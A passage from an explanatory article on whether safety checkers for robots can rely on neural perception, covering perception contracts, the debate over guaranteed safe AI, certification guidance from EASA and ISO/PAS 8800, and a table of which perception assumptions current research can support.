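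Perception contracts can offer more modest help with attacks. Astorga and colleagues point out that a contract gives attack programs a precise target, an image for which the network's error violates the contract. A program that searches for such images ignores errors that don't matter to safety. If it finds none, that is evidence that the network conforms to the contract, though the evidence is only as good as the search.

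### The dispute over guaranteed safety

These arguments are part of a wider dispute about whether anyone can prove an AI system safe in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model (here a predictive model, not a plan checker's stored graph) describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier checks the system against both. The verifier may produce a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

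They grade possible specifications from 0 to 7. Level 4 is a specification in formal logic whose basic concepts come from neural networks. A rule about people roughly fits this level when a neural detector decides where the people are. They also write that engineers may want to model a system's sensors with the highest rigour, even where they can model human behaviour only loosely. That is plausible for a lidar, but a camera whose images are interpreted by a neural network is much harder to model, for the reasons above.

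The paper says little about perception error. It acknowledges in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety, because safety also depends on the initial conditions, which have to be inferred from observations. For a mobile robot, these include where people are standing. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that must not harm anyone. The world model in that example covers the layouts of homes and the robot's limits, but not what the robot might fail to see.

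Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, go further and claim that physical, digital and even social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, disputes this, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and at best yield guarantees about rough approximations of the world. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they used it to check the code for bugs, not to prove that the landing would succeed. He also points out that no self-driving car comes with a formal guarantee that it will not crash, even though lives and a great deal of money depend on these cars. Finally, he objects that collecting data on initial conditions is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model, yet the proposal leaves it to a footnote.

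Hatfield-Dodds raises the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality well enough. RoboGuard's theorem is sound, for example, but somebody still has to show this for its graph.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, argues that the model can be inexact as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is imprecise but can still be correct, and that may be enough for a proof. Such a model doesn't need complete initial conditions. If observations during operation contradict the model, a monitor switches to a more cautious backup.

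The braking robot's margin relies on the same reasoning, so the reply works for errors with a known limit. It works much less well when the detector misses a person entirely, because a model that assumes an undetected person could be anywhere would never let the robot move.

The lidar analysis behind Perception Simplex gives a useful overapproximation for solid obstacles in clear air, though nobody has one for people seen by a camera. One sceptical commenter on the reply is therefore too sweeping in calling it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. The commenter is also mistaken that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor checks for signs that they have failed.

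Omohundro's comment on Dickson's post gives what may be the best practical answer: engineers should design systems they can verify instead of trying to verify existing perception software. Bansal and colleagues did this when they chose a lidar algorithm simple enough to analyse. A building's owner could go further by fitting doorways with light barriers that count people in and out, so that the robot wouldn't have to recognise anybody.

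Funding has partly moved towards problems where perception matters less. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a British government research programme that grew out of these ideas, as it stood in May 2026. The programme moved £18 million from training machine-learning models to tools for formal modelling and verification. It now sees less chance of a timely international agreement to deploy AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers can often know a system's surroundings exactly because those surroundings are also software. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. For a robot's plan checker, the perception contract would be the first thing to audit.

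### A name for the gap

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda, calls the problem the "neural-symbolic-physical assurance gap". In one of its examples, a pedestrian is missing from a scene graph, so later reasoning is formally correct but based on an inaccurate description of the street.

The agenda proposes *assurance-carrying interfaces* to reduce the gap. Perception would accompany a statement such as "there is a pedestrian" with the evidence for it, its uncertainty, when and where it is valid, and the conditions under which the detector is reliable. If those conditions fail, perception would have to report "unknown" or "degraded". A checker could then stop the robot from entering a region because the last clear view of it was ten seconds old. But this information is attached to detected objects, so it can't cover a pedestrian that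 perception missed. The interface would therefore also have to describe the space that perception classifies as empty.

The agenda treats contracts for neural components as documentation of assumptions and expected properties, not as guarantees in themselves. A threshold chosen by testing still rests on empirical evidence, even when a verified monitor uses it. The agenda also warns against combining proofs, statistics and simulation results into a single confidence score, because they depend on different assumptions. This is good advice for perception contracts, where correctness can be proved but conformance is usually a measured rate.

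### What certification guidance asks for

Certification bodies have issued guidance even though the philosophical dispute is unresolved. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says applicants should define the operational design domain, show that their data are complete and representative of it, estimate how well the trained model generalises to new data, and monitor whether the system stays within its domain during operation. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles from the same year, calls for manufacturers to provide safety requirements for the AI system, controls on data throughout its life, and an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

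Both documents call for a reasoned case for using learned perception, in which testing plays a large part, and neither makes a mathematical proof of conformance a general requirement. A perception contract would suit such a case because it states which errors matter and therefore what the tests should measure. Without one, a manufacturer may report an average accuracy that is a poor measure of the dangerous errors.

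The documents cover aircraft and road vehicles, not small indoor robots. For learning systems in general, the agenda on foundation models argues that certifying a single version before release is poorly suited to software that keeps changing. It suggests linking each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that engineers who replace a detector know which claims to re-establish. It lists connecting formal results to existing industry standards as a topic for further research.

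### Which assumptions can perception meet?

The answer depends on what the checker assumes. The table gives the strongest relevant results for four kinds of assumption.

| Assumption | What researchers have shown | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The error in a distance or position has a known limit | Li and colleagues: 98.6% of a landing aircraft's estimates met the contract, and all 30 landings were safe | Simulated images, with light and sun angle in a chosen range |
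| Perception reports every solid obstacle in the path | Bansal and colleagues: a geometric proof that a lidar algorithm separates obstacles from the ground | Clear air, surfaces that return the beam, obstacles of sufficient size |
| Perception gives each object the right label | Sundarsingh and colleagues: sets of labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability | New places resemble the calibration places, and objects don't move |
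| Nothing relevant is missing from the scene | Dixit and colleagues: enlarged boxes that cover every chair in a chosen share of new rooms | Similar rooms and stationary chairs |

Neural perception comes closest to meeting the assumption of *bounded geometric error*. Engineers can state the bound as a number, measure the error with other instruments and allow for it with a margin. They can also prove the whole system safe if they accept a model of the camera. The evidence is still fragile, since a changed camera setting undermined it for the drone that landed on a pad. An attacker who can move lidar points can also push the error beyond any reasonable margin.

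*Obstacle existence* has the strongest support, but from a classical algorithm. A neural detector can add to it by finding obstacles the lidar misses, such as a glass door with a sticker on it. As long as the robot stops when either the algorithm or the detector reports an obstacle, the detector can cause needless stops but cannot weaken the proof. Adding a detector in this way is probably the best use of a neural network in a safety layer today.

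Nobody has a proof about *object identity* in real images, and the specification argument is a reason to think nobody will. Calibrated sets of labels are a good substitute where the robot can still do its job if it treats a coat stand as a person. A determined test programme in a single building can establish a miss rate of one in several thousand. Establishing a rate of one in a million would require a second sensor and a check of how often the two sensors fail together. Concept labels are essential because a network trained only on decisions may have learned the wrong symbol.

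Plan checkers such as RoboGuard rely most on *completeness of the scene*, an assumption that no perception system can fully meet. A camera in the doorway can't see a person lying behind a desk, however good the network is. The designer has to weaken the assumption by treating any region that the robot has not recently seen in full as unknown. Perception then has to establish which parts of the floor it has seen, which is largely a question of geometry, and find the people in those parts. The second task is still a detection problem, but it is limited to people in plain view at a known distance, and testers can stage that situation as often as they need to.
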